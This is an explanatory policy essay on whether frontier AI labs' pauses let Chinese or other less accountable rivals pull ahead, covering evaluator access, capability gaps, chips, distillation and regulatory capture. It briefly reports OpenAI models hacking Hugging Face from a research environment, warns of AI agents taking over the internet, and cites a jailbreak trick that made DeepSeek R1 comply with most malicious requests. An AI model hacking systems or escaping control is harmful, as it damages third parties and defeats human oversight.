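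The pauses did not visibly change the order at the top. Karpf already thought Anthropic was ahead in mid-September. In November, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, still ranked an OpenAI model second on its Intelligence Index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Meta had introduced its most capable models on 12 October, but the one Artificial Analysis tested, Muse Wonder, scored only 44. The November rankings may be too early to show the full effect, because a pause in training can delay models that come out months later.

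| What the company held back | How long | What rivals did meanwhile | Where the company stood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the full GPT-2 | Nearly 9 months | Copied it and announced larger models | Still ahead in 2020 |
| Google: LaMDA | 18 months before ChatGPT appeared | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Behind for about three years |
| Anthropic: first Claude | Most of a year | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Behind at first, a leader by 2026 |
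| Anthropic: general access to a Mythos-class model | 9 weeks | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | Growing and profitable |
| OpenAI: Astra and some training | At most 5 weeks | Called for a slower pace from September | More demand than it could serve |
| OpenAI: frontier training | 11 days | Meta introduced new models soon afterwards | Second on one index in November |

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the companies chose when to hold back, perhaps only when they expected to lose little. Nobody knows what would have happened if they had not held back. Google, for example, might have embarrassed itself by releasing a chatbot earlier. An error in its first advertisement for Bard helped to wipe about $100 billion off its parent company's market value in a day.

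The 2026 cases show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without obvious damage. They are weak evidence about a pause of six months or a year, especially now that the leading companies are so close. In every case the companies that benefited most were also American, and none of the delays was long enough to test the fear that a careful company's restraint would give a Chinese developer the lead.

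### The statements of 12 September

Between OpenAI's two pauses, the heads of the largest AI companies publicly agreed that progress should slow. Amodei was the first, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for his change of mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of AI agents could behave. He feared that a similar group could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

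Amodei did not ask companies to halt training. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
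3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they do not slow the company down.

Other AI leaders replied within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was right but its details needed work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Altman's clearest promise was to give outside evaluators the same access that Anthropic had offered, but nobody specified a speed or a date.

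That night, Berkowitz reports, David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. Otherwise, he wrote, their proposal would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Altman partly agreed. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said OpenAI did not need a new law or an exemption from competition law to work on safety.

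Sacks was right that either company could slow down alone, and both later did. A joint limit is harder because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei also limited how much he would slow down, arguing that if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would move ahead.

### What the companies had done by December

| Step | Progress by early December 2026 |
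|---|---|
| Independent evaluators at Anthropic | Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began work in its offices in October |
| Independent evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements with four organisations in November, with narrower access than Altman had promised |
| Common standards and limits on speed | A voluntary White House accord on controls and audits, but no speed limit |
| Agreement with China | A hotline for reporting AI incidents |

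Anthropic gives its evaluators unusual access but can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) describes a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

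The arrangement has already produced a useful estimate. In November, the month after Amodei called for a slower pace, the outside evaluator METR estimated that models at his company, Anthropic, were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

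Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of the promise (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. But he thought the company was backing away from Altman's pledge and towards the weaker terms of the White House accord (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

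Anthropic went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws to control the pace of AI and announced several voluntary steps. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the main ones:

- Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse.
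- It began moving more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety and security, after dozens who had already moved.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable.

Customers keep the models they already have. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and he was willing to wait beyond January if necessary. He said no particular incident had caused the delay.

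*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's estimate of what a head start is worth suggests a smaller effect. A company with a 70 percent chance of finishing first would still have about a 68 percent chance after losing six weeks. Suppose that its AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 percent chance. The delay then reduces total risk if it lowers the risk from the company's own AI below about 9.7 percent. If the rival's risk were 50 percent, the company's would have to fall below about 8.8 percent.

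The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, although one morning's price is weak evidence about the long-term cost.

Häggström, who had criticised Bostrom's case for an early launch, thought the 14-day wait was far too short. He calculated that if AI needs six more generations to escape human control, the waits would add only 84 days in total (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei's proposed law would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Häggström complains that Amodei will not adopt this unilaterally. Over six generations, 90-day waits would add about a year and a half.

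### Why a careful company might want to lead

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not keep its safeguards at the required level, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing in its new policy that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

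The reasoning behind the change is a version of the displacement argument. A careful company loses its influence over how others build the most advanced AI if it falls behind. If it leads, it can study dangerous abilities first, use its lead to work on safety before anyone else catches up, and have more say with governments. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, Semafor reported. That supports a coordinated slowdown but does not commit Anthropic to stopping alone.

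Amodei adds another reason, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In a recent example involving the evaluators, Altman promised within hours to match Anthropic's offer. Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that leading makes it work better and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

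That admission is the weak point. *If ‘bad guys’ don't pause, do you?* (Remmelt, 2026) lists as one of the argument's premises that reckless rivals will learn from the careful leader and catch up sooner. A company that expects this has to weigh the safety it gains by leading against how much it speeds up its rivals. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also points out that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei concedes. If so, setting an example is a reason to stay near the front, but not to be first.

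The plan to use a lead for safety work also depends on having one. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month to use for this work when it reaches the strongest AI it can control. CA23 also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy.

A broader group of critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the critics accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change of policy. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.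 The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, so they did not agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

### Whether a lone pause could spread

In the autumn of 2026, writers on AI safety argued about a strategy they called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supports a global pause but opposes making SURA the main demand. Without a global pause, he would prefer that the more careful companies build a lead, use it for safety work, and release their AI only when a careless rival is about to overtake them.

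Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to the same thing as the cruder plan to dominate AI before the enemy does, because both groups consider themselves the good ones and accelerate for that reason. Tan's model shows why the groups' reasoning is risky. If each of two developers believes that its own AI is safer, both have a reason to hurry. Buterin's objection does not show, however, that the two groups are equally dangerous.

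Supporters of SURA can point to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) credits his resignation with bringing the safety debate to the wider public, and the two CEOs made their calls within days. One employee can therefore raise awareness by leaving, but it is less clear that a company would achieve more by stopping, since it would also give up its influence over the technology.

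The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a more limited pause, in which a company would stop research on making its models more capable, move the researchers to safety work and products, and ask other companies to join. If none did, it would resume the research. The company could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than writing one definition for a whole industry (Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*).

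The earlier example shows roughly when this gamble is worthwhile. Suppose a company with a 70 percent chance of finishing first pauses for three months, nobody follows, and it learns nothing useful. Its chance of finishing first falls to about 65 percent, and the total risk of catastrophe rises from 13 to 13.5 percent. If the rival joins and the pause cuts both developers' risks by a tenth, the total falls to 11.7 percent. On these invented figures, pausing lowers the expected risk if the rival is more than about 28 percent likely to join. If a joint pause halved both risks, the threshold would be about 7 percent.

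Irving recognises that a conditional pause is also difficult, because the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are slowing down, and companies do not usually act on such evidence. Rivals have an incentive to promise more than they deliver, as critics think OpenAI did with its evaluators. Anthropic's delay of its next model is a partial test, although Amodei did not make it conditional on what others do. On 5 December the delay was only five days old, and it was too soon to tell whether any rival would match it.

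## Who would take the lead, and to whom they answer

If nobody matches Anthropic's delay, OpenAI and Google will probably gain before any Chinese company does. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index in late October 2026, with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. These companies answer to the same courts and legislators, so a change of leader among them gives little support to the displacement argument, which requires a less accountable rival close enough to take the lead.

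### How far behind the rivals are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matches a score that Claude Fable 5.1 reached at the start of September 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the model was 64 days behind when it came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

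The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a longer gap. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind. It treats AI models like students sitting an exam. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. Fitting this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests gives each model a single score. By these scores, if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

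DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI picked its tests in advance and included some unpublished ones. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics contests, within three points of GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 sets of tests, with open-weight models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work.

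The gap also depends on the subject. Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the hacking lag at six to seven months in October, although some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the hacking lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models.

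| Estimate | Model | Gap | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 3 months | General ability |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | 6 months | General ability |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months | General ability |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 8 months | General ability, with some unpublished tests |
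| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months | Hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4–7 months | Hacking |

Some of the difference arises because CAISI tested V4 Pro before Moonshot released its two strongest models. All of these estimates compare models that people can use. Leaders sometimes hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so their lead may be longer than the table shows. A gap of three to eight months is much longer than Anthropic's six-week delay, but shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei would like.

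A lag of a few months can matter a great deal in hacking. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. By December, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three newer exercises, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Less than five months after the US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, anyone could download a model with similar skill at these exercises.

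### The shortage of chips

Chinese developers are much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest data centres in China. They used satellite images of the cooling units to work out how much electricity the computers could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. The estimate for Horinger is rough, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of the range is about 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

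The national figures are similarly lopsided. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

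But Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 12 times the Horinger estimate. It could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese developers can therefore use more computing power than the chips inside China provide, at least while foreign owners are allowed to rent to them.

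### What followers learn from the leaders

Another reason the gap in ability is so much smaller than the gap in chips is that followers can learn from the leaders' released models. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves much of the trial and error that the leader had to pay for.

If Chinese developers depend on distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too, but mostly after they had caught up. Suppose a follower is three months behind and half of its progress comes from copying. If the leader stops for a year, the follower can catch up in about three months by copying the leader's last model. It then has nothing better to copy, so it moves at half its old pace for the other nine months and ends the year 4.5 months ahead, instead of the nine it would have reached at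 full pace. If it had started eight months behind, it would end the year two months ahead instead of four.

There is good evidence that copying happens on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model while this was happening, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

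It is much less clear how much of China's progress depends on copying. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin doubts that copying explains most of that progress, since researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. He adds that nearly all laboratories distil one another's models, and that the American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. These points are fair, but a count of papers cannot show where a particular model got its abilities.

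The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. The commentator She Zongming (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese companies released no flagship model for about three months after American companies and security agencies stepped up their defences against distillation. Moonshot then launched K3.1 Pro in late October. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. She Zongming considers this the clearest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, and Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own design.

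It is not a clean test. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model is built on K3 and differs mainly in the training Moonshot added afterwards. Any copying could therefore have happened before the defences improved.

A harsher test began in November, when Washington and the American companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. Parekh describes an American lead of three to six months that could grow to nine. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the same upper figure. If the lead does grow, it will be hard to tell how much of the growth came from losing chips and how much from losing models to copy.

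### What China requires of its developers

In one respect, Chinese developers face stricter rules than American ones. Since August 2023, companies offering the public in mainland China generative AI that could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. No American state requires developers to wait for such approval.

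The assessment mostly covers the content of the model's answers. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company writes at least 2,000 test questions about 31 kinds of risk, such as inciting subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. At least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. The standard mentions biological weapons and self-copying AI as long-term concerns but sets no test for them.

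The registration rules also do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. This omission is serious for catastrophic risk because a model can escape its developer's control before the public uses it. OpenAI's models were still in a research environment when they hacked Hugging Face.

Since November 2025, companies in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to officials within four hours, or one hour if critical infrastructure is involved, but officials can keep the reports secret. People can sue AI companies, and in 2024 a court in Guangzhou made one pay damages for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. But citizens have little hope of winning a case about how the Communist Party uses AI, and China has no free press or opposition party to raise the issue for them.

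So Chinese developers do answer to someone: a government that can inspect and punish them quickly, but that voters cannot remove. This is reassuring if the main worry is that a company will ignore orders, but it offers no reassurance about what the government will order.

Voluntary frameworks cover some of what the law leaves out. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour and be open about their safety work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with warning levels for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Nobody outside the companies can enforce these promises, though the same was true of most American frameworks before the state laws.

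Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

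Practice may be improving. Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software before publishing the model's weights. Maier calls the company's account of this work frank and unusual for a product launch. The model still matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, so it must have kept some of its hacking skill.

### American companies with weaker records

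In independent ratings, some American companies score no higher than Chinese ones. In December 2025, a panel of experts graded eight companies for the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, and Google DeepMind got C. xAI and Meta got D, as did the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, and Alibaba got D−. No company scored above D for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI. The nonprofit SaferAI also put Anthropic and OpenAI first in 2025, with only 35 and 33 percent, but rated Meta slightly above Google. Raters work largely from what companies publish, so a secretive company may score worse than its practices deserve. These grades are also a year old.

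On these ratings, safety practice would suffer more if a pause by Anthropic put xAI in front than if it put OpenAI in front. But xAI does have to answer for its mistakes. Around the start of 2026, its chatbot Grok let people make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Reporters exposed the problem, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. xAI then restricted the feature. This kind of accountability comes after the harm, which is enough for many harms but not for a catastrophe.

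### Open-weight models and secret programmes

The publisher of an open-weight model has the least control over what happens after release. Users can remove the safeguards, and the publisher usually can't see who is misusing the model. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and wrote working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

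Open weights let anyone study a model, which closed companies rarely permit. They can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks such systems can stop millions of attacks. Henry Papadatos, who heads SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly excludes open ones.

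Secret government programmes would be the least accountable. The EU's AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American state laws apply to private developers. In a democracy, a few legislators and inspectors may have clearance to inspect these programmes, but the public has to rely on leaks. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Secret programmes in democracies can also cause harm. In 2017 hackers published tools stolen from America's National Security Agency, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

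There is no public sign that any government has a secret model ahead of the leading companies' models. Building one would be hard to hide, since Cottier and Bye could estimate Horinger's power from its cooling units. A government could more easily take over a company's model or data centre. It could do so whether or not companies slow down, and it would be more tempted to take over a very capable model.

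| | Testing before release | Incident reports | Liability in court | Outside inspection | Free press | Can the model be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Yes, largely on their own terms | To state officials within days | Yes | Some, by agreement; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Meta | Yes, but they have published less | The same | Yes | Little until the Illinois audits | Yes | Yes, unless the weights are public |
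| Chinese developers | Yes, mostly for content | To officials within hours, for serious cyber incidents | For private claims, hardly ever against the state | By the government | No | Only if the weights are private |
| Publishers of open-weight models | Varies | They cannot see most misuse | Hard to link harm to the publisher | Anyone can study the model | Depends on the country | No |
| Secret government programmes | Unknown | To superiors | Rarely | A few cleared officials at most | Only through leaks | Yes, unless someone steals it |

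Chinese developers are the only less accountable group clearly close enough to take the lead, and they also publish the best open-weight models. Anthropic says Chinese companies are beginning to keep their best models private. If this continues, outsiders would lose the chance to study those models, but the companies could withdraw them.

### What a lead is worth

Anthropic argues for staying ahead of China because of what the Communist Party might do with the best AI. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse, but powerful AI could replace them. Anthropic also expects that an army could use a new ability within weeks of a model acquiring it, and thinks a close race makes companies and governments less willing to spend time on safety.

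The company therefore wants tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Such a lead would change the argument about slowing down, because the extra time Amodei wants for safety work is more than three months but would fit within two years.

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes seven of Anthropic's assumptions. His main objection is that inventing a technology is different from putting it to use. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics instead of dramatic new weapons. China has been slow to adopt other digital technology, and its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Even if Chinese models matched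 American ones, he would not expect China to pull ahead in using them. He also notes that Amodei had forecast transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 before Anthropic's paper moved the date to 2028.

Ding's history is more persuasive about factories and armies than about hacking, because an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a software company has to reorganise its work to benefit from AI. A reader of his newsletter also complained that he barely considers AI speeding up its own development. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic strengthens that objection.

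Anthropic and Ding disagree less about who would see a dangerous Chinese model first. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American one did, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding concedes that the claim has some validity, because China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the government since 2021. But he cites a study that found the rule unclear about which companies it covers and how serious a flaw must be before they have to report it. The American government also gets early access to some models, but developers can refuse to give it.

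Graylin, a technology executive writing for the Asia Society, questions whether any lead can last. He argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals can copy any advance, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A laboratory lead may not help soldiers much either. He cites reports that the American military planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old Claude model because approving newer ones took so long. Graylin puts the gap with China at two to three months and says it narrowed while chip controls were tightening. He doesn't explain how he estimated the gap, and CAISI's estimate is about three times as long.

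Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line. The disagreement is over whether the leading country can stay ahead. Raschka's dates partly support each side. The major open-weight models he lists since 2024 reached the leaders' level after about two to six months, so each advantage was short, but none overtook the best closed model. America has stayed ahead by replacing each advantage before it ran out, and a long pause would interrupt that.

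A lead of a few months could be decisive if the leader can use it to do something that nobody can undo, such as disabling a rival's defences or using AI to make its own research much faster. Otherwise, losing first place temporarily does little harm. Nobody has shown which is true of the systems that companies expect to build next.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri disputes three assumptions behind the idea that countries should drop safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that deregulation does not give a country a lasting lead, noting that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one comparison shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Nor does it speed up innovation, in his view, because companies also hesitate when they do not know what they will be liable for. Finally, he argues that deregulation does not make a country safer,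 because it spreads tools for propaganda and biological weapons and makes it more likely that someone will deploy AI they cannot control.

His first point is a useful argument against giving up safety rules for a lead of a few months. It also suggests that restraint would do limited damage, because a rival's lead would be just as temporary if the careful country could resume development and catch up. His second point is the weakest as a general claim, given what Europe's privacy law did to apps and investment. It is more convincing for narrow rules with predictable duties.

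Chinese experts describe their own position as weaker than American politicians often suggest. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. According to Anthropic, an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". After Mythos Preview appeared, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. But people who ask for more chips or money have a reason to sound worried, and American companies have a reason to exaggerate China's strength.

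Some Chinese scientists and officials also fear losing control of AI. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Yoshua Bengio in calling for a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can safely drive fast without good brakes. These statements show that concern about catastrophe is respectable in China. They are weak evidence of what Chinese developers would do if American companies slowed down, because the party can change the official line and Chinese experts have little freedom to object.

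## Whether safety rules concentrate power

The displacement argument is about rivals who take the lead while careful developers wait. Other critics worry more about the careful developers. They think safety policy gives the leading AI companies and the government unaccountable control over AI, even if no rival gains anything.

Much of this worry is about regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. In his account, established firms welcome strict rules that keep new competitors out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture more broadly in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, as any policy that harms the public because of industry influence. Their definition also covers successful lobbying against a useful rule.

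### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). He blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. A month later, Anthropic warned of a cyberattack that used AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the warning a way to manipulate legislators into limiting open-weight models (Fortune, 2025).

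The argument resumed in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks cohosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it. Kahn reports that Amodei then defended the company's policies in a long post on X. Sacks replied that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

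Chamath Palihapitiya, another of the podcast's hosts, argues that outsiders can check how an open model behaves but have to rely on a closed company's account of its own model, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) also reports his warning that too many restrictions could drive investment out of the United States.

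Anthropic would benefit from rules that weakened its competitors, but its critics have interests too. Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi points out that Nvidia benefits when many customers train their own models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

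### Compliance costs

A fixed cost is hardest on the smallest companies. The highest estimate of the cost of complying with New York's bill was about $1.4 million in the first year. That would be 14 percent of revenue for a company with $10 million in annual revenue, but only 0.002 percent for Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this objection to mandatory testing, which it says only "deep-pocketed companies" could afford. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, in the same newspaper, says bank regulation helped big banks because they could pay for compliance departments.

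Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows that regulation can concentrate a market. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites that use outside companies for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They mostly kept the biggest ones, including Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. The overall increase had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

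A size threshold removes most of this problem. The main duties in the three state laws begin at $500 million of yearly revenue, and $1.4 million is less than 0.3 percent of that. Amodei cites California's threshold as evidence that Anthropic tries to slow the frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. But a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a dangerous model and still be exempt from most of the duties.

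### Limits on open-weight models

A law can rule out open-weight models without mentioning them. If it requires developers to keep safeguards in place after release, or to be able to withdraw a model, nobody who publishes the weights can comply. Sacks expects something like this from a proposed AI regulator that Amodei supports, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks calls the proposal a "Trojan horse" because he thinks voluntary standards would become compulsory.

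He also objects to treating Chinese open models as tainted by theft. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said this would discourage American companies from building on them, as Cursor and Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines have done with Kimi K2.5.

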